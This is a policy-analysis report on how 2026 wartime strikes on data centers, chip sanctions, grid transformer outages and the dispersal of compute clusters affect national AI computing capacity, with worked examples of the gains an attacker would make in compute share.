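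If B secretly destroyed 11.5 of A's 100 units while chip supply was frozen, B's compute share would rise from 33% to 36%. At the illustrative value used earlier, that gain would be worth about $28 billion a year, or $140 billion over five years, compared with $600 billion for destroying 40 units. In normal times, with both stocks tripling every year, the secret attack would be worth only about $25 billion.

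Even the smaller gains are far larger than the likely cost of carrying out the attack. B would worry mainly about how likely A was to find out and what A might do in response. A freeze would also make repeated small attacks more attractive because the losses would add up, whereas Iran could replace broken machines between attacks.

The strikes of June 2025 are a closer precedent for a freeze on chip supply than Stuxnet, because they destroyed most of Iran's working enrichment capacity at once and damaged its ability to rebuild. But they required open war against a country that had no nuclear weapons and whose air defenses Israel had already weakened. Neither the United States nor China could expect conditions that favorable against the other.

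## What happened to computing capacity when data centers were attacked in 2026?

Armed forces openly bombed data centers in two wars in 2026. Iran, the United States and Israel did so in the war that began in February, and Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's. The victims differed in how easily they could replace what they lost. Amazon could buy new accelerators and Ukrainian firms could rent servers abroad, but sanctions had kept Russia from legally buying AI chips since 2022. The attacks are therefore a rough test of whether a loss lasts longer when the owner can't buy new machines.

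### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power from data centers around the world, which it groups into regions. Each region has several availability zones, separate sites that can take over from one another. In the first days of March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone struck close to a site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes caused structural damage and cut power to the buildings, and firefighting caused water damage in some places.

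Cloud companies plan mainly for one zone failing at a time. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the drones disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, so customers with a backup in a second zone could still lose both. El País, as relayed by the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg, reports that the disruption spread to services in the United States, including Anthropic's Claude.

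At the end of April, AWS said that neither its Bahrain region nor its UAE region could support customers' applications and that recovery would take months, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). A second zone in Bahrain had failed that month, which took the whole region offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that on September 15, AWS announced it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. By September, most customers had moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

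Iran had attacked again in the meantime. On July 21 its Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nobody could verify this at the time, according to *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026). In August, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reported that satellite images showed extensive damage to an Amazon site there. The missiles could hardly have interrupted any service, since the region was already offline. But they may have destroyed machines and data that Amazon still hoped to save, which would help explain why it gave up on all of Bahrain's data but only part of the UAE's. AWS says only that the damage in Bahrain spread over several zones and exceeded what its backup design could withstand.

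Six months after the first strikes, Amazon had not restored either region, although it was free to buy chips. It also needed working buildings and electricity, and the war around the sites continued. The earlier example, in which state A receives all its planned chips after an attack, therefore omits repair time. If A had to repair its data centers before installing new chips, its lead would stay at 1.2 to 1 for longer even without a freeze, so a freeze would make less difference in the first months.

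Amazon lost little of its total capacity, since it has more than thirty regions and could move the work to others. The Gulf states lost more, because they wanted the machines on their own soil. The UAE had lobbied Washington for permission to buy AI chips and announced a 5-gigawatt complex, with a fifth of it meant for OpenAI. Well over a year after the announcement, nobody had signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The war may not be the only cause, but Goldman reports that insurers have become more reluctant to cover such projects, and an investment strategist told him that the attacks undermine confidence in the region.

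An attack in normal times can thus destroy a country's existing chips and also reduce its future supply by frightening investors. A global freeze would remove most of the second effect, because there would be few new chips to divert. But an attack during a freeze might have a similar effect if foreign owners responded by shipping their surviving accelerators home.

### Why Iran attacked, and the strikes on Tehran

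TechRadar's *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (2026) reports that, according to Iranian media, the March strikes were meant to identify the data centers' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. In July the Revolutionary Guard gave a similar reason for its attack, saying that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Exame's *Irã diz ter destruído o principal centro de dados da Amazon* (2026) reports that the Guard also called the July attack a response to an American strike the day before on Darkhovin, an Iranian nuclear plant under construction.

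Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But The Intercept (2026) found it unclear whether the damaged sites did any military work or whether the strikes hindered any army's use of AI. The United States can run its military software elsewhere, so an attack on two Gulf regions was unlikely to deprive it of much.

The Revolutionary Guard also published a list of 29 regional technology sites that it planned to strike, including sites owned by Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The list shows that Iran regarded American technology companies in general as part of the enemy's war effort. It is weaker evidence that Iran wanted to reduce America's stock of AI chips, most of which is in the United States.

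American and Israeli forces also hit data centers in Tehran linked to the Revolutionary Guard in the first days of the war, according to UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Goldman describes an American attack on an Iranian data center as a response to Iran's strikes on its neighbors' data centers. The link to the Revolutionary Guard suggests an ordinary military purpose, and both motives could easily have applied. Iran's military doesn't publish the state of its servers as AWS does, so outsiders have no comparable record of what was lost or how long repairs took.

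### Russia's strikes on Ukraine

In late September Russia began a series of strikes on Ukrainian data centers, which it said Ukrainian military intelligence was using, though Kyiv had reported such attacks since March, according to El País. One strike on a building in Kyiv's business center killed four people and cut off the internet for 100,000 households in the region, TechRadar reports. Between September 23 and the second week of October, Russia damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

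MiroHost, which hosts websites and registers internet addresses, lost its Kyiv data center to a Russian strike on September 23, but only about one customer in 20 noticed any effect. The company had reserved enough capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to cover such a loss, Stokel-Walker reports in a *Scientific American* article translated by Interfax-Ukraine. Many other Ukrainian services run on Amazon's cloud and can move to another country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*.

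Ukraine's recovery depended on other countries having spare machines. Websites need only a modest number of ordinary servers, so spare ones are easy to find. An owner of thousands of AI accelerators would have a much harder time replacing them during a global freeze in chip supply, when foreign providers would have few to rent and many customers competing for them. The owner could reserve some in advance, as MiroHost did, but would have to leave them idle until an attack or take them away from other work when one came.

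### Ukraine's strikes on Russia

Yandex runs Russia's main search engine and sells many of the services that Google, Amazon and Uber provide elsewhere. Ukrainian drones hit its data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on October 8, another in Kaluga the next day, and a third in Vladimir on October 11, according to América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios*. Yandex lost three of its six data centers in four days, but had rehearsed for the loss of only one.

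The damage caused Yandex's email, file storage, payments and maps to fail or slow down, along with the services of banks, online shops, the state railways and several state news outlets that rely on its cloud. The company shut down the Sasovo and Vladimir sites completely.

On October 14 drones hit a site at Balakovo that belongs to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and one of its main AI developers. América TeVé calls it a data center and AI hub. The site was still under construction, according to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* (2026). That would explain why a Sberbank executive could say the bank's services hadn't suffered. Four days later Ukraine struck a data center in St. Petersburg that serves VKontakte, VK's social network.

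In a Politico report relayed by Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, a senior official familiar with the operation said that the Ukrainians wanted to show the Russians that two could play this game. The Antena 3 article adds that the strikes on data centers were also meant to disrupt military planning and communications. Ukraine was already bombing other economic targets, such as Russian oil refineries and the warehouses of online retailers.

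### How sanctions limit Russia's supply of chips

Before 2022, Russia designed some processors but depended on foreign factories to make them. TSMC in Taiwan made almost all the chips for its two main designers, MCST and Baikal Electronics, according to *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard* (Urusov, 2023). TSMC stopped deliveries almost immediately after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That June, Taiwan banned exports to Russia of chips above certain limits on speed and complexity, set so low that they rule out nearly every modern processor.

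The United States had also banned all companies from selling Russia chips made with American equipment or designs. Violators risk losing access to American technology, which discourages even Chinese manufacturers. Urusov recalls that the American commerce secretary threatened to shut down SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, if it supplied Russia. Even if a factory agreed to make its chips, a Russian designer would face the same long rework as Nvidia would if it left TSMC.

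Russian factories can't fill the gap. They make microcontrollers and specialized chips for the military and industry, but nothing comparable to a modern server processor. According to Sokolov in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, the government hopes to master 28-nanometer production, a technology from 2011, by 2030.

Smugglers supply some of the hardware Russia lacks. In December 2025 the Russian firm Delta Computers announced a server that holds up to 20 Nvidia H200s, which no one may legally export to Russia. The firm's founder admitted that it still depends on foreign chips. The announcement doesn't show how many of these servers the firm can build. Sokolov, a Ukrainian military analyst, thinks Russia can't scale up its use of smuggled hardware. A Russian university office that advises the government estimates that the country is three to five years behind the United States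 and China in generative AI.

This makes Russia the closest real example of a one-sided freeze. Some chips still get in, as they do in China, but Russia has no equivalent of Huawei making AI chips at home, so it has to import almost every replacement despite the sanctions. It also can't turn to its allies as easily as Ukraine does, because Russian law requires companies to store data inside the country and China's internet is largely closed to outside services.

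### What happened to Yandex's supercomputers?

Yandex trains its models, including YandexGPT, on three supercomputers built from Nvidia A100s. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov stood in Sasovo, and Galushkin stood in Vladimir. Chervonenkis was the 19th most powerful supercomputer in the world in 2021, but by October 2026 its speed would have ranked 101st, according to Tom's Hardware. Sanctions have kept Yandex from upgrading it. The three machines hold a few thousand A100s, equivalent to more than 1,000 H100s, which is a tiny part of the world's stock but a large amount for a Russian company.

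Two accounts of what happened to them conflict. T-invariant, an independent Russian-language science outlet, reported that the attacks had put all three out of service indefinitely because soot got into the servers and caused widespread short circuits. Cleaning the servers could take up to half a year, and replacing ruined A100s would take years under sanctions, according to *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), UA.News' Ukrainian summary of T-invariant's investigation.

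On October 26, Yandex said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places. They would resume training language models "once brought back online", according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

The accounts agree that the machines weren't running. Yandex conceded that this was the case on October 26, more than two weeks after the first strike. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the condition of the chips, and Yandex had good reason to play down the damage, to calm investors and customers and to avoid telling Ukraine what it had hit. T-invariant's forecast, which reached English-language readers through a Ukrainian outlet, may be too gloomy, as early guesses based on the size of the fire were. Tom's Hardware had judged the machines unlikely to survive.

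Both may also be partly right. A server covered in soot doesn't work until someone cleans it, but its owner could still call it unharmed if the chips survive. By November 10, the only new detail about the three machines in Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) was that Yandex had moved them. Yandex's later progress reports were about customers' files and cloud services.

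How much computing Russia lost depends heavily on which account is closer to the truth. Suppose the sanctions last another five years and the A100s would have worked throughout. Yandex would lose about 3% of that work if the supercomputers came back after two months, and 10% if cleaning took six months. If the chips were ruined and Yandex couldn't replace them, it would lose all of it. A freeze matters a great deal in the last case and very little in the other two, because an owner whose chips still work doesn't need to replace them.

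Copies of Yandex's trained models probably survive, so the main loss would be its ability to train new ones. Tom's Hardware expects that Yandex would have to train them on Chinese infrastructure if its machines were gone.

### How quickly Yandex recovered

Yandex restored its services much faster than it could have replaced its equipment. Its key services were working again by late October, and it opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, according to Vedomosti, a Russian business newspaper. Yandex Disk, which stores users' photographs and documents, had 96% of its data back by October 28, according to iXBT, a Russian technology site. The figure reached 99.55% by November 19, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры*, and 99.99% by December 2.

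Yandex recovered 97.16% of the data that business customers had stored in Yandex Cloud. Critical damage to equipment permanently destroyed the other 2.84%, which Meduza puts at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Only customers without backups on the platform lost data.

The 2.84% figure doesn't measure how many machines the drones destroyed. A data center can lose many servers without losing data if other servers hold copies, and it can lose a lot of data if a single ruined storage system held the only copy. The loss does show why customers' data is harder to back up than a model, since the data Yandex lost would take up as much space as about 100,000 copies of Kimi K2.6.

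Meduza reports that experts told Kommersant replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months. Yandex could hardly have bought enough new servers in 13 days, so it presumably put rescued machines or ones it already owned into other buildings. iXBT reports that the company was spreading its computing over independent outside sites. Three of its own six data centers were still working. Yandex nevertheless withdrew its revenue forecast for the year, which suggests it expected the damage to be costly even with most services restored.

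Yandex reopened within weeks under sanctions, while Amazon's Gulf regions were still down after six months. Amazon could send its customers to other countries and had little reason to hurry back into a war zone, whereas Yandex had to keep its services inside Russia or lose them. Search, email and file storage also run mostly on ordinary servers, and Yandex could cut back on less urgent work. Reopening does not show that Yandex had recovered its AI capacity, which it had concentrated in three machines that were still offline in late October.

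Ukraine would have found it difficult to measure how much computing power it had destroyed, even though it attacked three large buildings in full view of satellites and millions of users. Automated traffic from Yandex's network fell to 0.4% of its recent peak after the first strikes, and President Zelensky said the bombing had disabled Russian bots. But most of that traffic probably came from programs that index web pages, according to TechRadar. The internet company Cloudflare also found that bot traffic had moved to other hosts. Oleg Shakirov, a cybersecurity researcher, told Politico in mid-October that nobody really knew how bad the damage was.

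### What does an attacker gain from a rival that can't buy chips?

Attacking a state under sanctions shifts compute shares less than it seems to, even though Russia's position suggests that such a state is an attractive target because it cannot replace what it loses. Suppose again that A has 100 units and B has 50, and that only B is cut off from new chips. A's stock grows by a factor of 2.6 a year. This time A attacks and destroys 20 of B's units, or 40% of them.

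| | A's share without the attack | A's share after the attack | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 67% | 77% | 10 points |
| After one year | 84% | 90% | 6 points |
| After two years | 93% | 96% | 3 points |

When only B's chip supply is frozen, B never replaces the 20 units it lost, but A's gain from the attack still shrinks because A pulls so far ahead that the missing units hardly affect the ratio. If neither side could buy chips, A's gain would stay at 10 points.

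The damage still matters if B needs a fixed amount of compute, for example to train a model for its army. That describes Russia's situation better than a race for compute share does. Ukraine isn't trying to build more AI clusters than Russia, and Ukraine's allies already own most of the world's accelerators. Destroying all three supercomputers would have barely changed the balance of compute between Russia and those allies.

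### Did any attacker aim at AI capacity?

None of the attackers said they wanted to gain an advantage in AI by destroying a rival's computing capacity. They cited military use and retaliation, and both fit the choice of sites reasonably well. In a comment on the attacks, El País recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who fears that AI could turn against humanity, once suggested using airstrikes to destroy data centers in countries that refuse to limit computing power. His motive was similar, but he wanted to slow everyone's AI rather than improve one state's position.

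Some observers think AI played a larger part than the official reasons suggest. Analysts quoted by Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, connected the March strikes with AI's growing strategic role. The Conversation (2026) is more skeptical and suggests that Iran may have chosen the Amazon sites because they were easy to hit, but it expects commercial data centers to become regular targets as countries depend more on AI.

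The strongest hint that Ukraine wanted to hold back Russian AI is its choice of sites. Two of the three Yandex sites housed supercomputers, and Sberbank's was an AI hub that was probably not yet providing any service whose loss would hurt civilians or disrupt the army. But these sites were also among the largest data centers of the largest Russian companies. The site in Kaluga housed none of the three supercomputers, and the one in St. Petersburg served a social network. Even at Sasovo the target is uncertain, because Yandex shares former factory premises there with Sasta, a machine-tool maker that supplies defense companies. Tom's Hardware reports that nobody has established whether the drones were aimed at the factory or the computers.

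An attack on clusters would also have little effect on the AI that Russia already uses in battle. Sokolov describes drones that navigate without satellites and lock on to targets by themselves, using small onboard processors such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin. Those drones would keep flying even if every Russian supercomputer were offline. Developers might need a cluster to train a better version of the software, but the models that fit on a drone are so small that a few smuggled servers would probably be enough to train them.

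## What happens to a cluster when its substation or transformers fail?

A fault or an attack that cuts the power can stop an AI cluster even if every server survives. In normal times this can be worse than losing chips, because a large transformer can take years to arrive, while factories make new accelerators every week. Under a freeze, losing chips would be worse, because manufacturers would still make transformers but nobody could replace a ruined chip. In an outage, the owner would lose only the work its chips would have done in that time, which depends on how long repairs take and whether the chips can run somewhere else.

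### How power reaches the chips

Electricity travels long distances at very high voltage, which reduces the energy lost as heat. The line ends at a substation, a yard of switches and transformers, where a large power transformer lowers the voltage. The data center's own cables and smaller transformers then carry the power to the buildings and lower the voltage again. Batteries and diesel generators provide backup if the outside supply fails.

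Suppose one of state A's sites holds 3,000 of its 10,000 racks, or 30 of its 100 units of compute. At 120 kilowatts a rack, the servers draw 360 megawatts (MW). The best large data centers use another 10–20% for cooling and other overheads, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), so the site needs about 400 MW, roughly as much as 330,000 American homes.

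Those homes would draw their power through thousands of small transformers, but the site draws it through one or two substations with a few very large ones, since a single unit can carry several hundred megawatts. Engineers plan for the failure of any one line or transformer, so ordinary faults seldom cut off a big customer. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid standards, found that the system performed reliably in 2025, the American Public Power Association (2026) reports. But if several large components failed together, the rest of the local network could not carry 400 MW in their place. The owner could not quickly add another connection either, because new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the IEA.

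Backup power covers much shorter outages. Batteries carry the load for the seconds or minutes that diesel generators need to start. A generator burns about 270 liters of fuel per megawatt-hour, so running the whole site for a day would take about 2.6 million liters, or roughly 85 road tankers. Operators usually store enough fuel for hours or a few days and expect the utility to fix the fault by then. They may install less backup for training than for services, because a training run can resume from its last saved state.

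### How long a new transformer takes

Published waits for large transformers range from about two years to more than five. *Strengthening America's Grid Supply Chain* (2026), by Jereza, the head of the US Department of Energy's Office of Electricity, puts the wait for critical grid equipment at two or more years. An industry survey in the IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) found waits of up to four years for large power transformers, and average waits had almost doubled since 2021. ColoradoBiz reports that the wait for transformers that raise the voltage of a power station's output averaged 143 weeks in 2024 and passed 160 weeks in early 2026.

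The longest wait estimates come from MRO, a regional body that works under NERC. Its *Material and Equipment Unavailability* reports that waits for large substation transformers rose from one or two years before 2020 to more than five in 2024, and that some critical components take seven years or more. The estimates cover different equipment, and some are averages while others are extremes. They also apply to customers who wait their turn. A government could ask a manufacturer to prioritize an emergency order, so a cluster that mattered to national security might wait much less.

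Manufacturers can't easily speed up, because they build most large transformers to order. Pereira (2026), in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a Department of Energy presentation, says they make only about 1.3 units of each design and that the largest weigh around 400 tons. Adding production is also slow, because factory equipment can take two to four years to arrive and engineers need time to learn custom design, according to a Hitachi Energy executive in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026).

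The United States has few transformer manufacturers. The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would supply 80% of the country's large high-voltage transformers in 2025, according to E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*. China is the world's largest producer of transformers, so a Chinese cluster would probably wait less time for a replacement than an American one.

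That difference in repair time could matter as much as the number of chips each side loses. Suppose A has 100 units and B has 50, and each loses power to 30% of its chips. If A needs three years to restore power and B needs one, A's lead in working chips stays at 2 to 1 in the first year, with 70 units to B's 35. It then falls to 1.4 to 1 for the next two years, with 70 units to B's 50.

A chip freeze could shorten or lengthen these waits. Data centers now compete with utilities for the same equipment. ColoradoBiz cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that data centers' share of the electrical equipment market could reach 40% in its faster-growth scenarios, up from just under 2% in 2020. If nobody could get chips, developers would cancel many new data centers, which would free some factory capacity. But a war in East Asia that stopped chip production could also interrupt American transformer imports,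 some of which come from South Korea. A memory shortage or an export ban would therefore be more likely than a war to shorten the waits.

### Spare transformers

Utilities can avoid the queue for a new transformer if someone has a suitable spare. American utilities run several sharing programs, in which members keep spares for one another or pay a company to hold them. The oldest, set up after the September 2001 attacks, requires members to sell spares to a utility that loses a substation to terrorism, once the president has declared an emergency. Smaller utilities have been slower to join. *Electricity Grid* (2023), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal programs for Congress, said the Department of Energy intended to encourage them to join.

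A NERC standard requires planners to study what would happen if a utility lacked a spare for equipment that takes a year or more to replace (PJM, 2026), but MRO points out that the standard doesn't require a firm solution. The study considers the missing transformer under normal conditions or alongside one other failure, which is much milder than damage to several transformers at once.

The owner of a large cluster could buy its own spare transformer for a small fraction of what the chips cost, even though prices for some transformers have risen by four to nine times in five years, according to Jereza. At the earlier price of $600,000 for eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, the 216,000 chips at A's 30-unit site would cost about $16 billion. Even if a large transformer cost $30 million, a spare would add only about 0.2% to that. The harder part is ordering early enough, because a spare ordered today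 might not arrive until 2029.

### Idled chips and destroyed chips

The example below measures the loss in unit-years, the work that one unit of compute does in a year. If chip supply stayed frozen for five years and no chips wore out, the 30-unit site would do 150 unit-years of work running without interruption.

| What happens to the 30-unit site | Unit-years lost | Share of the site's work lost |
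|---|---|---|
| Dark for one month | 2.5 | 2% |
| Dark for 18 months | 45 | 30% |
| A third of the chips destroyed | 50 | 33% |
| Dark for three years | 90 | 60% |
| Dark for five years | 150 | 100% |

An 18-month outage therefore loses almost as much computing work as the permanent loss of a third of the chips, and a 20-month outage loses just as much. If replacing a transformer took as long as the freeze lasted, cutting the power would lose as much work as destroying every chip, at least until chip supply returned.

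The attacker's gain is also similar in the two cases. During the 18-month outage, A has 70 working units to B's 50, which raises B's share of working compute from 33% to 42%. If B instead destroys 10 of A's units, its share rises to 36% for five years. If a 100% share is worth an illustrative $1 trillion a year, the outage is worth about $125 billion to B and the destruction about $119 billion.

An outage, though, takes 30 units away from A at once, so it is worse for A than destroying 10 units if the contest will be decided within months. If the contest will be decided late in the freeze, destroying the 10 units matters more, because the idled site would be back at full strength by then.

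Wear makes an outage less damaging relative to destruction. If running chips fail at 9% a year and idle ones don't, A would lose about 30 unit-years from the outage and about 40 from the destruction. After five years, the site that went dark would have about 22 working units, compared with 19 if nobody had attacked it. This assumes that the owner keeps the idle machines dry and clean, which should take only a small generator. Chips usually survive a sudden loss of power, unlike some of Iran's centrifuges in the April 2021 outage at Natanz.

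In normal times the comparison changes because A can buy more chips. If A's stock were tripling every year, 10 destroyed units would equal less than three weeks of its purchases. A new grid connection would be much harder to get, and without one A might have nowhere to put its new machines. Transformers also have a longer wait than high-end memory. *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp, summarizes the IEA's 2026 estimates as two to three years for transformers and one to two for high-end memory.

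### How long repairs took after attacks

In April 2013, unidentified attackers damaged 17 large transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, causing more than $15 million in damage, according to *Utility Attacks* (2014) by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The utility avoided a general blackout by bringing in power from other plants in the region, and its big customers hardly noticed. The substation was working again after 27 days. No manufacturer could have built 17 large transformers in that time, so crews must have repaired most of the damaged ones or used spares.

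The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* traces the mandatory physical security standard of 2015 to the Metcalf attack. The attack is a limited precedent for a long outage, because the damage was repairable and the surrounding grid had power to spare. A 30-unit cluster would lose about 2 unit-years in a 27-day outage, a small amount even in a chip supply freeze.

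Russia's campaign against Ukraine's grid, which began in October 2022, is a harsher test. Ukraine stopped exporting electricity that month and had rolling blackouts through the winter. It resumed exports in April 2023, when repairs and milder weather had given it a surplus. Crews often restored some service within days by rerouting power and using stored equipment, but replacing the largest transformers took much longer. Allies sent transformers from their own stocks, but much of Ukraine's high-voltage network runs at Soviet-standard voltages that most of Europe doesn't use, so only some foreign spares fit.

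In the spring of 2024 Russia shifted its attacks to power stations and disabled about 9 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity, roughly half of Ukraine's peak demand the previous winter. Blackouts followed that summer, outside their usual season. Russia kept attacking, so crews had to repair some sites several times, and blackouts were still recurring in the winter of 2025–26. The repeated attacks make it hard to tell how long any one repair would have taken in peacetime. The 2023 recovery suggests that a whole system under attack takes about six months to restore with foreign help.

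A single large cluster could wait longer than that. Operators of a damaged grid can ration power by giving each district a few hours a day, but a training run can't make good use of a few hours at unpredictable times. A 400 MW site would also compete with homes and hospitals for power and spare transformers. According to Kauf's IEA slides, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people. Whether to supply the cluster or the city first would be a political decision.

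### Generating power on site

A site with its own gas-fired power station can keep running when the grid connection fails. Many American developers plan to build one because they can't get a grid connection soon enough. Kauf counts 47 GW of such projects, proposed or under active development. The IEA reports that only about a fifth of them had begun clearing land or building, and expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centers worldwide by 2030.

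The IEA calculates that, to be reliable, these power stations need 30–70% more capacity than the data center uses, or 520 to 680 MW for the 400 MW site. AI workloads make reliable supply harder because, as IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports, server demand at AI data centers repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, faster than a gas turbine can follow by itself.

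An owner that ordered gas turbines only after an attack would wait about five years, longer than for a replacement transformer. Smaller turbines mounted on trailers arrive sooner, and some American developers have used them while waiting for a grid connection. Both kinds need a gas pipeline, so the site would still depend on an outside supply. The best-protected site is one that built its own power station early and later joined the grid as well, because it would lose power only if both supplies failed.

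Even partial power would reduce the loss. If the site could generate 200 MW, it could run half its chips. It could also run all of them at lower speed and do more than half its usual work, since chips use less energy per operation at lower speeds. At half output, the site would lose about 22 unit-years in an 18-month outage instead of 45.

Batteries could not carry a site through an 18-month outage. That is about 13,000 hours, and even a very large battery that could run the site for 100 hours would cover less than 1% of it. The IEA expects data centers worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, mainly to smooth swings in demand, and a site with its own turbines needs them for the same purpose.

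### Moving the chips to the power

If a site will be without power for years, its owner can move the chips elsewhere. A rack of GB200 chips weighs about 1.4 tons, so 3,000 racks would fill a few hundred trucks. Moving them is far easier than moving a 400-ton transformer, and racks are much more standardized.

A freeze would make it easier to find room for chips from a disabled cluster. Data centers fill up gradually, and the IEA notes that they often start with larger grid connections than they need. If chip supply stopped, companies would have finished buildings and working connections with space that new chips would normally soon fill. Wood Mackenzie expects American data center capacity to grow from about 24 GW to 110 GW by 2030, ColoradoBiz reports, so a freeze in the next few years would probably leave many sites partly empty.

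Cooling would be the main obstacle to moving the machines to another site. Recent AI racks need liquid cooling, which the IEA lists among the features that are difficult or costly to add after construction. The owner would therefore need empty space in modern AI halls, or months to convert older ones. Moving also risks damaging the machines, and a cluster split among several halls suits inference better than a very large training run. Even a quick move doesn't guarantee a quick restart, as Yandex's three supercomputers showed.

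Even a slow, partial move would save a lot of computing work. Suppose A finds room elsewhere for 20 of its 30 idle units and has them running after four months, while the other 10 wait 18 months for a new transformer. The outage then costs about 22 unit-years instead of 45, the same loss as destroying about 14% of the site's chips. B would lose much of its gain from cutting the power within months, whereas A could not recover destroyed chips by moving them.

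## How well can clusters be protected by dispersal and hardening?

An owner can limit the damage by moving chips after an attack, and can also make an attack less worthwhile beforehand. Dispersal spreads compute over many sites, so each successful attack destroys less of it. Hardening makes each site more difficult to damage. Both measures would matter more in a freeze, when nobody could replace destroyed chips. How much they could help depends on how concentrated the chips already are.

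### How concentrated is AI compute?

Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and share an owner or operator. In late 2026 its list covered 99 such sites, with 15.7 GW of capacity for servers. The five largest, all in the United States, had 4.4 GW, or 28% of the total, and the other 94 averaged about 0.12 GW. The largest, Colossus 2, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and had 1.2 GW.

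Compute is less concentrated than the list suggests, because Epoch AI searched for the largest sites first and had traced only about a quarter of the world's total by spring. The five largest sites held the equivalent of 4.9 million H100s. If the world's stock kept growing at its mid-2026 rate, it reached about 38 million by the end of November, so the five held about 13% of it, or 18% of the American part. If state A in the earlier examples were like the United States, its five largest sites would hold about 18 of its 100 units, and the attack that destroys 40 units would have to hit many other sites too.

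Computing capacity may be becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold for the world's stock, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the two rates could be equal. The two largest planned sites, due in late 2027 and early 2028, would hold the equivalent of about 3.5 million and 3.7 million H100s. A freeze on chip supply before then would leave them mostly empty.

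Computing is usually more concentrated in a single company or a small country than in the United States. Yandex kept all three of its supercomputers at two sites. Even when there are many sites, most of them can be close together. Russia had 181 data centers in February 2026, according to *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026). But a former head of Yandex Ukraine estimates that about 80% of the country's data centers are in and around Moscow, within reach of Ukrainian drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*.

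### Spreading inference and training

Inference is easy to spread across sites. One rack can answer a request by itself, so sites that run the same model don't need to exchange data. Distance also adds little delay. Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between data centers in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, which is less time than a model takes to write one token at 35 tokens a second.

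Training is harder to disperse, because the chips must keep the model's weights in sync. In the usual method, data parallelism, many copies of the model train at the same time on different parts of the data. At each step, every copy computes how its weights should change, then the copies exchange these changes and all apply the average. A slow link or a failed machine can therefore hold up the whole run.

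The link speed that each site needs is roughly

S ÷ (H · s)

Here S is the size of the changes, s is the time one step takes and H is the number of steps between exchanges. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, S is 8 trillion bits. If a step takes 30 seconds and the sites exchange changes after every step, each site needs a link of about 270 billion bits a second. If they exchange every 24 steps, 11 billion is enough.

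In DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers developed, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies are merged. The copies drift apart in the meantime, so merging them gives a poorer update than constant exchange would. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's main limitation.

In a newer version, the sites don't wait for one another. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, split training among eight independent groups of chips at Google. Models with up to 9 billion parameters scored about as well on text and image tests as models trained in the ordinary way, and the groups needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The method also worked with a mix of older and newer chips, which would help an owner who had to keep old machines in use during a freeze.

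The same design limits the damage from failures. Douillard and colleagues simulated training on 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. Ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for training in eight groups. With 150,000 chips, the figures were 88% and 98%. Spreading out a training run could therefore make it more efficient at very large scale. Losing one of eight sites to an attack should have a similar effect to a large hardware failure, in that the run would lose about an eighth of the work but continue.

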